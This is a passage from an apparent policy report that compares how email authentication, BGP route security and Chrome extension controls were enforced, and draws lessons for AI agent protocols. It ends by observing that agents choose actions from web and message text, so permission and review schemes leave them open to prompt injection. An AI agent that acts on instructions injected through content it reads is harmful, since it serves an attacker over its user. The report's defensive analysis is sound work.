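| 1,024 bits | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 bits | 8% to 9% | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| 4,096 bits | 11% to 13% | 11% to 13% |

All of the errors occurred at Microsoft and were temporary errors, in which the receiver cannot complete the DKIM check and may refuse the message. Longer keys produce longer DNS responses, and Hager and Petrlic conclude that Microsoft's systems handle these badly. The pattern of errors fits that explanation, but their direct evidence is weaker. The faulty Microsoft server they identified answers other people's lookups of Microsoft's addresses and may not be the system that fetches senders' keys.

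Whatever the exact cause, the fault harms the sender, which cannot fix it. The sender can only switch DNS providers or use a shorter key, which is easier to break. A dominant receiver that enforces strictly can therefore push senders towards weaker security when its own systems are at fault.

#### Mailing lists and private rules

Google exempts forwarded and mailing-list messages from its alignment requirement. The exemption helps mailing lists such as the gardening club's, but it does not bind other providers. One version of Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* requires these messages to have ARC headers, in which a forwarder records the results of earlier checks. Another version omits this requirement, so list operators who want to comply have to guess whether it applies.

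Google's rules for email senders are a small example of a larger problem with private enforcement. Google decides who is a bulk sender, what complaint rate is too high and when the rules change. It has said it will probably require both SPF and DKIM to align in the future. A sender who disagrees cannot realistically stop writing to Gmail users. The IETF's procedures are slower, but they let outsiders read and object to a proposed rule before it takes effect.

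Concentration also had advantages. Three companies could coordinate on nearly the same requirements, so a sender who met Google's was close to meeting Microsoft's. A small business would have found it harder to satisfy dozens of mid-sized providers with different rules.

#### Fraud from authenticated senders

DMARC only stops a forger from using someone else's exact domain. A fraudster can register `shop-sale.example`, publish correct records for it and send fake invoices that pass every check. They can also display the shop's name beside an unrelated address. Herr and Levine exclude both tricks from DMARC's scope and note that a pass does not mean a message is safe. According to Wen, invoice scams were still "incredibly prevalent" at the end of 2024, almost a year after the bulk-sender rules began.

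The same limit applies to the hostile calendar invitation, whose sender may have a properly authenticated address. In email, authentication at least helps the receiver's other defences, because a provider can link complaints to a domain and block it. The fraudster then has to register a new domain and build a reputation from nothing.

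## Route security in BGP and the cost of acting alone

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to one another which addresses they can reach. BGP does not check whether these announcements are true. Engineers later designed optional safeguards, as they did for email, but no single network can enforce them the way Gmail enforces its rules on bulk senders. Protection usually requires one network to publish a signed record and others to reject routes that contradict it.

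### How networks announce addresses

Each network, or autonomous system (AS), has a number and announces blocks of addresses, known as prefixes, to its neighbours. The neighbours add their own numbers and pass the announcement on. The list of numbers is the path, and the network at its far end is the origin. A higher figure after the slash in a prefix means a smaller block. A /22 contains 1,024 addresses and a /24 contains 256.

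A router often receives several routes to the same address block and chooses among them according to its operator's policy. Operators usually prefer routes through customers, who pay them, then routes through peers, with whom they exchange traffic for free, and finally routes through providers, whom they pay. Among routes of equal cost, they prefer the shortest. When announced blocks overlap, the router uses the route for the smallest block that contains the destination address, even if that route is longer or more expensive.

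*Beyond the Next Hop* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that BGP does not verify that an origin network has permission to announce a prefix. Anyone who runs a network can therefore announce somebody else's addresses, on purpose or by mistake.

### The YouTube hijack of 2008

On 24 February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing part of YouTube's address space as its own. Its provider, PCCW Global, passed the announcement on to the rest of the world. The table is based on the timeline in *YouTube Hijacking* by RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates addresses in Europe and the Middle East.

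| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Before the hijack | YouTube announces `208.65.152.0/22` |
| 18:47 | Pakistan Telecom announces `208.65.153.0/24`, a quarter of that block |
| 20:07 | YouTube announces the same /24 |
| 20:18 | YouTube announces the two /25 halves of the /24 |
| 21:01 | PCCW Global withdraws Pakistan Telecom's false route |

The false route reached its widest spread within two minutes. Routers preferred it to YouTube's own route because it covered a smaller block of addresses. When YouTube announced the same /24, routers had two routes to the same block, and many still chose Pakistan's. YouTube's /25s were smaller still and should have brought back all the traffic, but far fewer networks received them.

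PCCW Global could have stopped the hijack most easily, because it could have limited which prefixes it accepted from its customer. RIPE NCC pointed out that network operators can keep such announcements from spreading by configuring their networks suitably. But the hijack harmed YouTube and its users, and YouTube could not configure PCCW Global's routers.

### How the RPKI checks an origin

A route can be false in two ways. The network that originates it may not have permission to announce the addresses, as in Pakistan Telecom's case, or its path may be forged to include a handover that never took place between two networks.

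The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) deals only with origins. It works as follows:

1. The address holder signs a Route Origin Authorization (ROA). This record names a prefix, the network that may announce it and, optionally, the smallest block that network may announce within it.
2. Other operators run software called a validator, which downloads everyone's records, checks the signatures and sends the results to the operator's routers.
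3. The router compares each announcement with the records. The route is valid if a record matches it, invalid if records cover the prefix but none matches, and "not found" if no record covers the prefix.
4. The operator decides what to do with the result. It can reject invalid routes, rank them lower or keep using them.

Suppose the operator of AS64500 holds the block `203.0.113.0/24` and signs a record that allows only AS64500 to announce it, and only as a /24. The operator of AS64501 wants to intercept traffic to the block. The table shows how a third network would evaluate three announcements of it.

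| Announcement | Path | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Honest route | 64500 | Valid |
| AS64501 claims to be the origin | 64501 | Invalid |
| AS64501 claims a direct link to AS64500 | 64501, 64500 | Valid |

The forged path passes because it ends in the right AS number, and the router does not check whether AS64500 ever sent AS64501 the route. The forger's only disadvantage is that its path is one network longer than the honest route would be from the same place. Without the signed record, the router would classify all three announcements as "not found", and most networks would accept them.

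### A theft through a valid route

On 17 August 2022, an attacker used this trick to steal about $235,000 from users of Celer Bridge, a service for converting cryptocurrencies. Madory explains in *What can be learned from recent BGP hijacks targeting cryptocurrency services?* that Celer Bridge ran partly on Amazon's addresses, and that the attacker announced a /24 block of Amazon's addresses with a path that ended in one of Amazon's network numbers.

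Amazon had published a loose record that let three of its networks announce blocks of any size from a /10 down to a /24, so the false route, a /24, was valid. Amazon was announcing only a larger block, so there was no competing route for that /24.

If the record had allowed only an /11, the false /24 would have been invalid, and Arelion, the carrier that passed it on, rejects invalid routes. The attacker could still have forged a path for the whole /11 but would have had to compete with Amazon's own route. Strict records take more work, because the holder has to update them whenever it changes how it announces its addresses. Madory stresses that origin checks are meant to limit accidents and cannot alone stop a determined attacker.

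### How many networks publish and how many reject

NIST, the US standards agency, runs a public monitor, *Validation Results of Unique IPv4 Prefix/Origin Pairs using Global RPKI*, which tests every prefix-origin pair that a collector in Oregon receives each day. On that monitor, coverage in the Asia-Pacific region rose from 55% to 77% in a few months of 2026, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. Worldwide, IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026) found that 70.3% of routed prefixes were valid in September 2026, up from 54.0% a year earlier. Much of that rise came from China. Outside China, the share of IPv4 addresses in valid routes grew only from 58.0% to 63.2%.

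Rejection of invalid routes is harder to measure because it happens inside other people's routers. *RoVista+* (Chung, 2026) describes an experiment that measures it indirectly. The team announced its own prefix and controlled the server from which validators download the records for that prefix. It could therefore give one validator a test record that made the route invalid and all the others a record that made it valid. If a network then stopped responding, either that network or one of its providers was rejecting invalid routes.

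Of 21,827 networks tested, 2,942 (13.5%) were protected, but only 1,127 (5.2%) rejected invalid routes themselves. The 13.5% figure probably understates the protection that an ordinary record gives, because such a record reaches every validator and all the rejecting networks act on it together.

IPinfo's data fit that reading. The median valid prefix reaches 596 of the routers that feed two public archives of BGP data, the median prefix with no record reaches 595, and the median invalid prefix reaches two. A few networks can have this effect if they carry much of other networks' traffic.

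Some traffic still goes to the wrong network. Between April and July 2026, Tian and colleagues traced IPv6 traffic from 1,811 networks towards prefixes with an invalid announcement. Fewer than 10% of the traces led only to the invalid origin when another route was available, compared with about a quarter when there was none.

Another limit is how slowly changes to the records take effect. In Chung's measurements, a change took one to two hours to affect routing. The YouTube hijack lasted a little over two hours, so a record that YouTube signed after it started might have taken effect only near the end.

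### Two duties with different incentives

An address holder can publish a record to protect its own addresses. Amazon did so within a couple of months of a 2018 hijack that sent users of a cryptocurrency wallet to a fake site. Publishing mostly takes staff time and carries the risk of a mistake. According to Kentik, an error in a new record for North Korea's four routes cut the country off from the internet. But a record does nothing until other networks act on it, and the holder cannot make them do so.

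An operator that rejects invalid routes mostly protects other people's addresses. Its own customers also benefit, because their traffic is less likely to reach an impostor, but they are the ones who complain when a site stops loading. The cause is often a mistake by the site's owner. Tian and colleagues looked at 3,838 IPv6 prefixes with invalid routes on one day in June. For 66.8% of them, the same network was also announcing a larger block that covered the prefix and either passed the check or had no record, which suggests that few of these cases were hijacks. They also found that invalid prefixes with an innocent explanation stayed reachable from more networks than unexplained ones, so some operators may be keeping invalid routes to stay connected.

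An operator that rejects a false route while its neighbours accept it is not fully protected either. If a network had rejected Pakistan Telecom's /24 in 2008 but its neighbour had accepted it, the network would have sent its YouTube traffic to that neighbour along the legitimate /22 route, and the neighbour would have forwarded it to Pakistan. An operator can inspect its own choice of next network, as Tian and colleagues point out, but not what happens to the traffic after that.

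Operators also cannot yet reject routes that have no record. *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (2025) reports that doing so is not currently recommended. An operator that rejected these routes today would lose most of the roughly 30% of prefixes that are not valid. Address holders who don't publish records therefore stay connected, and a hijacker can still take their addresses without producing an invalid route.

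A2A's signed agent cards also work only if someone signs the cards and callers check the signatures. The number of signed cards doesn't show how many callers reject an agent whose signature fails. A customer or regulator who wants to know whether the safeguard works has to measure both signing and checking, and may have to find a separate party responsible for each.

### BGPsec and the early adopter's problem

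BGPsec was designed to make paths verifiable. Each network signs a route before passing it on, and the signature covers the number of the next network. In the example above, AS64501 could not forge its path, because it would need AS64500's signature on a handover that never happened. This only works if every network on the path takes part. If one does not, the route continues as ordinary BGP without a usable chain of signatures, and a network that refused all such routes could not reach any network that had not adopted BGPsec.

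Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013), in *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, asked how much BGPsec and similar designs would help during this long transition. They simulated attacks on a map of 39,056 networks from September 2012. They assumed that origin checks already worked everywhere, so the attacker m used the remaining trick and claimed a direct link to its victim d in an ordinary, unsigned announcement. Their measure of security was the average share of other networks whose traffic still reached the victim:

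`H(S) = average over all pairs (m, d) of safe(m, d, S) / (|V| − 2)`

Here S is the set of networks that use BGPsec, V is the set of all networks, and `safe` counts the networks that keep a legitimate route to d. Subtracting 2 leaves out the attacker and the victim. The benefit of a deployment is `H(S) − H(∅)`, the improvement over nobody using BGPsec.

Even then, at least 60% of networks avoid the attack on average, because the forged path is one step longer. How much protection BGPsec can add depends on how operators rank a signed route against a cheaper or shorter unsigned one. Lychev and colleagues took these rankings from a survey of 100 operators, 29 of whom did not answer the question.

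| Rank of security in choosing a route | Operators who chose it | Most networks that could avoid the attack | Largest gain over origin checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above cost and path length | 10% | About 100% | About 40 points |
| Below cost, above path length | 20% | 89% | 29 points |
| Below both | 41% | 75% | 15 points |

These are upper limits for any choice of adopters, and realistic deployments fell far short of them. When the 13 largest carriers and the edge networks they serve (together a fifth of all networks) adopted BGPsec, destinations in that group gained less than 0.2 points on average unless operators ranked security above cost. When half of all networks took part, the gain across all destinations was about 24 points, but only if operators ranked security first.

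Lychev and colleagues call the main cause a protocol downgrade attack. In one of their examples, a web-hosting company has a signed, direct route to the carrier Level 3, which it pays as a provider. An attacker falsely claims a link to Level 3, and the company receives this unsigned route through a peer. Traffic through a peer is free, so the company's routers switch to the false route. The company has paid for BGPsec but loses its protection during the attack.

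A network's adoption of BGPsec can help or harm other networks that have not adopted it. In one simulation, a US Defense Department network escapes an attack because Cogent, its provider, has adopted BGPsec. In another, a Polish provider falls victim to an attack because its provider has switched to a signed but longer route, which makes the attacker's path look shorter. An operator deciding whether to pay for BGPsec would see little of the benefit and none of these side effects in its own accounts.

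The study is old and simplified. It weights tiny and huge networks equally and assumes that everyone ranks security in the same way. But the general pattern held when the team added more than 550,000 possible peer links that the map might have missed. The pattern depends on operators preferring cheap routes, which they still have good reason to do, so the main conclusion seems safe even if the exact percentages are out of date.

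BGPsec appears to be hardly used outside tests. The likely reason is that measures that work only once everybody has them are rarely adopted, as Compton (2022), a network engineer, wrote on an operators' mailing list.

### ASPA and protection for pairs of networks

Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) addresses forged paths by having each network sign a list of its providers. Any other network can compare a path with these lists, and networks don't have to sign individual announcements.

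Suppose AS64500 publishes a list of its providers that does not include AS64501. When a router receives the forged path from a customer or peer, every step from the origin should lead from a customer up to its provider. The step from AS64500 to AS64501 fails this check, so the path is invalid. If AS64500 had published no list, the result would be "unknown" and the router would accept the route. A path received from a provider can include one link between peers in the middle, so the forged link may pass as that link unless the lists of other networks on the path rule it out.

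ASPA can therefore help as soon as one network publishes a record and another checks it, even if the networks between them do neither, which makes early adoption more worthwhile than with BGPsec. Designers of agent protocols have a similar choice. The signed chain of agents that Lotfi and colleagues propose for A2A resembles BGPsec, because an agent that adds no entry leaves a gap in the record. If a company instead published a signed list of the agents allowed to act for it, any recipient could check the list without help from the agents in between. The list would contain less information than the chain, but only two parties would need to adopt it for it to be useful.

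Publication of ASPA records is growing quickly from a low base. According to APNIC (2026), the registry for the Asia-Pacific region, the number of networks with a record rose during 2025 from 87 to 556, which is about 0.5% of all networks. Zhang (2026) reports in *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them* that the number had reached 4,136 by 16 November 2026. That is roughly 4% by APNIC's measure.

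Zhang also explains why such counts are a poor measure of protection. In 70 of the records, the network declares that it has no providers. Seven of these belong to large transit networks that each appear in paths to about four fifths of all prefixes, while 53 belong to networks that appear in no path. Each record counts once, although Cogent's can expose many false paths and an unused network's almost none. Nine of the 15 networks that other publishers most often name as their provider, including Hurricane Electric and Lumen, publish no list themselves. An attacker could try to exploit this by forging a longer path through one of those nine.

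Much less is known about how many networks check paths against these lists. In a June 2026 talk, Bruijnzeels (2026) showed a question mark for the uptake of ASPA validation. The verification method was still an IETF draft in November. Cloudflare engineers quoted by InfoQ (2026) expect "a long road" because validators, signing tools and routers all need new software.

### What moved adoption

Large transit networks did most to make rejection effective. When Chung's team gave Comcast's validator the test record, 94 networks lost contact at the same moment, which indicates that Comcast was filtering for all of them. Smaller networks rely heavily on such providers, so they get the protection without doing anything, but they lose it if they switch to a provider that does not filter. Cloud companies also contributed, Amazon by publishing records and Google by rejecting invalid routes at its public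 DNS service.

Registries had more influence on publishing, because they issue the certificates and run the websites where most holders create their records. ASPA adoption accelerated after RIPE NCC added it to its web interface in November 2025 and ARIN, the North American registry, followed in January 2026. A national registry can move even faster. China's registry began publishing records for the country's main internet providers in April 2026, and coverage rose from 4% to 81% by July, according to Kentik. One record grew from 69 authorizations to 19,975. China had been the largest laggard for years, so the obstacle was evidently not technical. These figures do not show how many Chinese networks reject invalid routes.

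Members of MANRS (Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security), a voluntary programme, commit to good routing practices. Kentik notes that China Telecom joined in late 2020 after several major routing leaks, and that no major leak has involved a Chinese telecoms company since. This is weak evidence that the programme works, because a company that chooses to join may already have decided to improve.

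### US proposals and their limits

In June 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed the country's first reporting duties on BGP security in *Reporting on Border Gateway Protocol Risk Mitigation Progress; Secure Internet Routing* (2024). Every broadband provider would have to write a plan for securing its routing. Large providers would file their plans and could stop filing detailed updates once they met a security threshold, while small providers would only have to produce a plan on request (FCC announcement, 2024). JD Supra notes that the proposal focuses on origin checks and leaves path validation aside.

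Industry groups objected. Two months earlier, when the FCC first hinted at regulation, the Internet Society had warned that it could have a "catastrophic impact" worldwide (Morris and Polk, 2024, *The US FCC Signals a Dangerous New Course on BGP Security*). That seems exaggerated for a duty to write and file plans. Cisco argued more plausibly that prescriptive rules could discourage the engineers who develop routing standards (Communications Daily, 2024). The same report includes a comment that the plan would leave transit providers "completely unaffected". This is a serious weakness, because transit providers' filtering protects everyone else.

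The proposal does not appear to have become a binding rule, and federal policy has since moved away from it. In June 2025 the White House's executive order *Sustaining Select Efforts to Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* deleted an earlier order's statement that BGP is vulnerable to attack. It also dropped the instruction for NIST to publish updated guidance on BGP security, according to Latham & Watkins (2025). In November 2025 the FCC (2025) reversed a separate ruling on telecoms carriers' cybersecurity, called the requirements proposed alongside it ineffective, and pointed to its voluntary work with providers. That decision did not concern the BGP proposal, but it makes a routing mandate look unlikely for now. Large US networks therefore still decide for themselves whether to reject invalid routes, and smaller networks and foreign address holders bear some of the consequences.

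## Browser extensions and control by the browser vendor

A browser vendor can enforce a rule on every copy of its browser, whereas nobody can make every network on the internet reject false routes. Extensions, the small programs that add features such as ad blocking or grammar checks, depend on that control. In Chrome, Google decides which permissions an extension may request, blocks access it did not request, reviews it before publication and can switch it off on users' machines. Extensions resemble agent tools more than email or routing does, because they are outside developers' software acting with the user's own access to mail and accounts.

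### From manifest to update

Suppose a developer writes a Chrome extension that adds a "propose a time" button to the webmail site `mail.example`.

1. The developer writes a manifest, a file that lists the browser features and websites the extension needs. This one asks for access to `mail.example` and for storage, to save the user's preferences.
2. The developer submits the extension to the Chrome Web Store, where Google reviews it.
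3. The user installs it. Chrome warns that the extension can access `mail.example`, and the user accepts or cancels. Storage triggers no warning, because Google considers it relatively harmless.
4. While the extension runs, Chrome checks which features it uses. If its code tries to read the user's bookmarks, Chrome refuses, because the manifest does not mention them.
5. When the developer publishes an update, Chrome installs it automatically. It warns the user again only if the new version needs more permissions.

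Google's *Declare permissions* says developers can also mark a permission as optional, so that Chrome requests it only when the user needs it. Chrome shows as few warnings as it can while keeping them accurate, according to *Extension Permissions*, a document from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Google says Chrome can disable an extension when an update adds required permissions. This discourages developers from quietly widening their access, but it also gives them a reason to request more access than they need at the start.

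### What the vendors share

Browsers have had extensions since 1997 (Mercier, 2025), but W3C did not start its working group for them until May 2026. An earlier draft from the WebExtensions Community Group, *Web Extensions*, was not on the path to becoming a standard.

W3C's *WebExtensions Working Group Charter* (2026) covers the permissions model, including how an extension may ask for the user's consent, as well as the programming interfaces, the manifest format and shared tests. It leaves packaging, signing, stores and user interface details to each vendor. The vendors have therefore agreed to standardize the request for consent but not the screen that displays it, and MCP's maintainers could do the same.

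The charter also expects browsers to offer features beyond the common ones. A developer may be able to write one extension for several browsers, but only Google decides whether to accept it into the Chrome Web Store.

### A design for honest developers

Older Firefox extensions ran with all of the user's privileges, much as a local MCP server can today. They could read any file and start other programs. Barth, Saxena and Boodman (2010), in *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities*, examined 25 popular ones and found that 88% needed less than this. They proposed a system, which Chrome adopted, with three protections:

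- **Least privilege.** An extension gets only the permissions in its manifest.
- **Privilege separation.** Each extension has two parts. One works inside web pages and has few powers, while the other holds the permissions and stays away from web pages.
- **Isolation.** The browser keeps the extension's code apart from the page's code and from the browser itself.

In the webmail example, a hostile email would have to take over the part of the extension that works inside the page, then trick the other part into using its permissions. Even then, the attacker could reach the user's mail but not the user's bank.

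Google designed Chrome's extension system for well-intentioned developers who make mistakes. Barth explained this choice in the Chromium Blog's *Security in Depth* (2009) by noting that some honest extensions record a user's passwords and send them to a central server, just as a malicious one might. Google planned to rely on its store to deal with malicious developers. It expected their extensions to earn a poor reputation and attract few users, and it would remove any that were discovered. Heule (2015) later called the assumption that extensions are not malicious a fundamental shortcoming of Chrome's system.

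#### Results from 100 extensions

In *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012) checked how well Chrome's design protected extensions written by honest developers. They reviewed 100 extensions from June 2011, the 50 most popular and 50 chosen at random, and found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of them.

Isolation worked best. Only three extensions had a flaw in the part that works inside web pages, so privilege separation was rarely needed. Permissions also limited what an attacker could reach. Of the 27 extensions with a flaw in the privileged part, 12 would have given an attacker access to every website and the other 15 to less. Without permissions, all 27 would have exposed everything the browser can do.

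Relying on developers to follow good practice voluntarily worked poorly. In 31 extensions, at least one vulnerability came from ignoring two simple precautions, one of which was using an encrypted connection when available. Carlini and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of Chrome banning risky techniques outright. Because they reviewed 100 extensions, each figure in the table is both a count and a percentage.

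| Ban | Extensions it would fix | Extensions needing changes | Extensions it would break for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted scripts in the privileged part | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Scripts written directly into a page's HTML | 15 | 79 | 0 |
| Turning text into code while running | 3 | 30 | 2 |
| Unencrypted requests for data | 17 | 29 | 14 |
| The policy Google chose for Chrome 18 | 27 | 85 | 2 |

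The Chrome 18 policy combined the first three bans and removed every flaw that the team had found in the extensions' privileged parts, but most developers had to rewrite some code. Google could impose this heavy burden because developers who refused would have lost access to Chrome's new extension features. The policy's success in removing these flaws is good evidence for mandatory defaults in the SDKs of agent protocols, at least for mistakes that software can detect.

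### Review and remote removal

Google reviews every submission using automated systems and staff, according to Google's *Chrome Web Store review process*. Most reviews take a few days. Reviewers look more closely at new developers, large code changes and requests for access to all websites. Google has tightened this process over the years. Around the release of Chrome 70, it banned deliberately unreadable code and let users limit an extension to particular sites, as ITPro's *Google to lock down Chrome extensions* reported.

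Google also re-examines extensions that it has already published. The consequences depend on what it finds.

| Finding | In the store | On users' machines |
|---|---|---|
| Minor violation | The extension stays while the developer fixes it, typically within 7 to 30 days | Nothing changes, and users get no notice |
| More serious violation | Google removes it at once | If the problem lasts several weeks, Chrome disables the extension, but users can turn it back on |
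| Malware or another extreme violation | Google removes it at once | Chrome disables it everywhere, and users cannot turn it back on |

The maintainers of the MCP registry have no equivalent of this last power.

### How much harm got through

*What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) examines extensions that Google removed between July 2020 and May 2023. Google had classed 10,426 of them as malware, about 4% of the roughly 253,000 extensions in the data. These 10,426 had 280 million users in total, counting a person once for each extension installed.

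The malware had been in the store for an average of 380 days after its last update. Hsu and colleagues call this a lower bound, since an extension could have been harmful before that update. But the figure could overstate how long some extensions were harmful, because older extensions could load new code from a server and turn malicious without an update. The count of 10,426 is more clearly too low, because it includes only malware that Google caught.

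Reputation did not work as Google had expected in 2009. About half of the malware extensions had no ratings, and the rest had a median rating of 4.997 out of 5, almost the same as harmless extensions. A quarter of the malware extensions had more than 5,000 users, while three quarters of the harmless ones had 220 or fewer.

Permissions also did little to distinguish malware from harmless extensions. Malware requested more permissions, but mostly the same kinds. It rarely asked for access to all websites. Many malware extensions instead listed dozens of Google's own domains, possibly to avoid the closer review that broader requests attract. If so, attackers had learned from the review policy which requests to avoid.

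Hsu and colleagues also found signs that Google was missing extensions it could easily have caught. Nine screenshot extensions had an identical background script. Google removed three of them for policy violations on three different dates over two months, though nobody had updated them in between. Comparing the code could have flagged the other eight after the first removal. Security flaws in honest developers' extensions lasted even longer. Half of the extensions that researchers had identified as vulnerable in 2021 were still available and still vulnerable two years later.

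Other samples give a worse picture. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) cites a 2021 analysis by the network company Cato, which classed 87 of the 551 Chrome extensions on its customers' networks as malicious. Recent campaigns have also been large. In August 2026, *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, 2026) described one such campaign. It affected about 80,000 users, according to TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026). Two months later, *Researchers Uncover 319 Chrome Extensions Hijacking Search Traffic* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported on a group of extensions with 13.4 million installs. The extensions sent users' searches through servers their operators controlled.

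### The Cyberhaven compromise

An extension can also become harmful when an attacker takes over an honest publisher's access to the store. This happened to Cyberhaven, a data-security company, in December 2024.

An attacker wrote to the support address that Cyberhaven had published for its extension. An employee followed a link in the message to a genuine Google page and gave an application called "Privacy Policy Extension" permission to act on the account. The employee had multi-factor authentication and Google's Advanced Protection switched on, but no authentication prompt appeared, according to Cyberhaven (2024). That permission let the attacker upload a new version of the extension without the employee's password, and the new version passed Google's review.

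The times below come from Ting (2024), in *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it*.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 December | The attacker gains access to the store account |
| 25 December, 01:32 | The malicious code becomes active |
| 25 December, 23:54 | Cyberhaven's security team detects it |
| 26 December, 02:50 | The malicious code stops being active |
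| 26 December, 10:09 | Cyberhaven notifies affected customers |

The code was a copy of the real extension with a few additions. It downloaded a list of target websites, collected login tokens and advertising account details from Facebook users, and sent them to the attacker. It seems to have relied on permissions customers had already granted, in which case Chrome had no reason to warn them about the update.

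Attackers compromised the publisher's account, and Google's review failed to stop their malicious update. The attack reached only browsers that automatically updated during the 25 hours the malicious version was available. Automatic updates also delivered the clean version later, so switching them off would have been a poor remedy. Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) cites an investigation by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, which found that the same campaign may have compromised more than 30 other extensions with over 2.6 million users. DomainTools' *Cyberhaven Breach Likely Part of a Long-Term Criminal Campaign* (2025) traced the campaign back several months.

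Google was in a position to provide several of the missing controls. Cyberhaven complained that the store gave publishers few ways to monitor their accounts and did not let them sign their own extensions. Requiring a signature from a key kept outside the store account would probably have stopped this attack, because permission to upload would not have been enough to publish an extension. But Cyberhaven had also let employees approve outside applications without a security review, a practice it ended after the attack.

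### ModHeader and the hidden spyware

The browser extension ModHeader lets web developers change the headers of the requests their browser sends, so it has a legitimate reason to handle web traffic. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Stripe OLT found a hidden spyware component in version 7.0.18, according to SC Media's *Malicious ModHeader extension pulled from Chrome and Edge stores* (2026). The component could record the domains a user visited, encrypt them and send them to an outside server once a day. The extension had more than 1.6 million downloads across Chrome and Edge.

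It is unclear how much data the extension took. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts get Google, Microsoft to pull trusted ModHeader*, wrote that it was sending out the domains users visited, while SC Media reported that the collection was off by default. Either way, the code, the encryption key and the upload schedule were all inside the package, where a reviewer could have found them. Review failed at both Google and Microsoft, which removed the extension only after outsiders reported it. SC Media warned that people who had already installed it were still at risk. If that was true in Chrome, Google had not yet used its power to disable malware remotely.

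The researchers attributed the attack with low confidence to a Chinese-speaking actor, citing evidence that included Chinese text in the code and emails routed through Lark, a workplace messaging service. SC Media does not mention a change of owner, though one is often suspected in such cases because a buyer gets the existing users along with the code. In *extension malware* (dan, 2021), a thread on a forum for Chromium extension developers, one developer replied that they had received more than 100 emails asking to buy an extension with just 60,000 users. A buyer who keeps the same permissions can publish an update without triggering a new warning, so users may not know that they now depend on a different developer from the one whose permission request they accepted.

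### Manifest V3 and the content blockers

With Manifest V3, the third version of its rules for Chrome extensions, Google moved part of the responsibility for safety from extension developers to the browser.

Under version 2, Chrome could pass every web request to the blocker. The blocker's code compared the address with a long list and returned a decision to allow or block the request. Under version 3, the blocker gives Chrome a list of rules in advance, and Chrome checks each request against them. A blocker no longer has to see a user's traffic to block ads, so users don't have to trust its developer as much.

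Chrome can now also suspend an extension's background code when it is idle, and Google now requires extensions to include all their code in the package it reviews. Google's *Troubleshooting Chrome Web Store violations* applies this requirement even to an extension that downloads complex commands as data and interprets them. Simeon, who worked on developer relations for Chrome extensions, said the requirement exists because remotely loaded code is dangerous and malicious developers often exploit it.

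According to *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025), Google announced version 3 in 2018, stopped accepting new version 2 extensions in January 2022 and planned to finish phasing out version 2 by June 2025. Hsu and colleagues found that almost 62% of extensions still used version 2 in July 2023.

#### Objections from the makers of blockers

Google earns most of its money from advertising, so many users and developers suspected that it wanted weaker ad blockers. Makers of ad blockers also objected to version 3's limits of 30,000 predefined rules per extension and 330,000 across all extensions in a browser. A fixed list adapts less easily to new kinds of ads. The makers also feared that ads would appear briefly before a suspended blocker restarted. They doubted Google's claim about speed because earlier research had found that version 2 blockers did not slow the browser significantly.

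In response, Google consulted the makers of blockers and raised the number of rules allowed. It also adjusted how long background code may run. Blocker makers also found workarounds. uBlock Origin's developer released a separate version that relies entirely on rules Chrome applies itself.

#### What happened to ad blocking

*Privacy vs. Profit* compares the old and new versions of four popular blockers on 114 websites. On average, the new versions blocked 0.04 fewer ads and 1.62 more trackers per site, and neither difference was statistically significant. Stands, one of the four, blocked about 30% more trackers than before. The results were similar on two further samples of websites.

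This is good evidence that the worst predictions were wrong for ordinary users, but weaker evidence that nothing was lost. The researchers used default settings, loaded mainly home pages from a European address and counted display ads but not video ads. They also compared the groups as if each had visited different websites, although all visited the same ones. A site-by-site comparison would have been more likely to detect a small loss. The study also cannot show how well blockers might have worked if their developers had not spent years adapting to the new rules.

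#### What happened to safety

The study measured ad blocking and did not test whether version 3 made extensions safer. Recent cases give little reason to think it did. Cyberhaven's attacker put the malicious code in the package and downloaded only a configuration, and ModHeader's spyware was also in its package. The ban on remote code makes such attacks easier for reviewers to find, but it protects users only if reviewers find them.

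Version 3 also left a gap by still letting extensions monitor network requests. *Declare permissions*, whose sample manifest uses version 3, lists this among the things an extension can do with access to a site. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* explains that an extension with this power can read a password as the browser sends it. Google thus restricted how blockers intervene in traffic more than it restricted how a thief can watch it. This weakens security as an explanation for the limits on blocking, though it doesn't prove that Google acted to protect its advertising business. The ban on remote code has a much better security justification.

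### What permissions leave open

Chrome can enforce permissions thoroughly because it runs the extension's code. An extension can get the user's bookmarks only through Chrome, so the rule against undeclared access covers nearly all of Chrome's users, even when a developer is careless or dishonest.

An agent host does not have the control over most tools that Chrome has over extensions. It can refuse to call a tool, but it does not run a remote server's code and cannot see what the server does with a call. MCP's tool labels do not give the host this control because they are only hints. For a local server, a sandbox could impose restrictions as Chrome does for extensions, provided someone decides what each server may access.

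Neither Chrome nor an agent host can tell from a permission whether an allowed action serves the user. A webmail extension needs the same permission to read messages whether it is looking for a free hour on Thursday or copying the messages for a stranger. Likewise, an assistant's permission to send email doesn't show whether a particular email serves the user.

Agents are harder to review than browser extensions. An extension's package is fixed once Google has approved it, so a good enough reviewer could in principle work out what its code will do with its permissions. An agent's model chooses each action as it runs, partly based on text from web pages and messages. A reviewer could read every line of an honest email tool and still not know whom the agent will write to. Host vendors who copied all of the extension model's reviews and permissions would therefore still be exposed to prompt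 injection.

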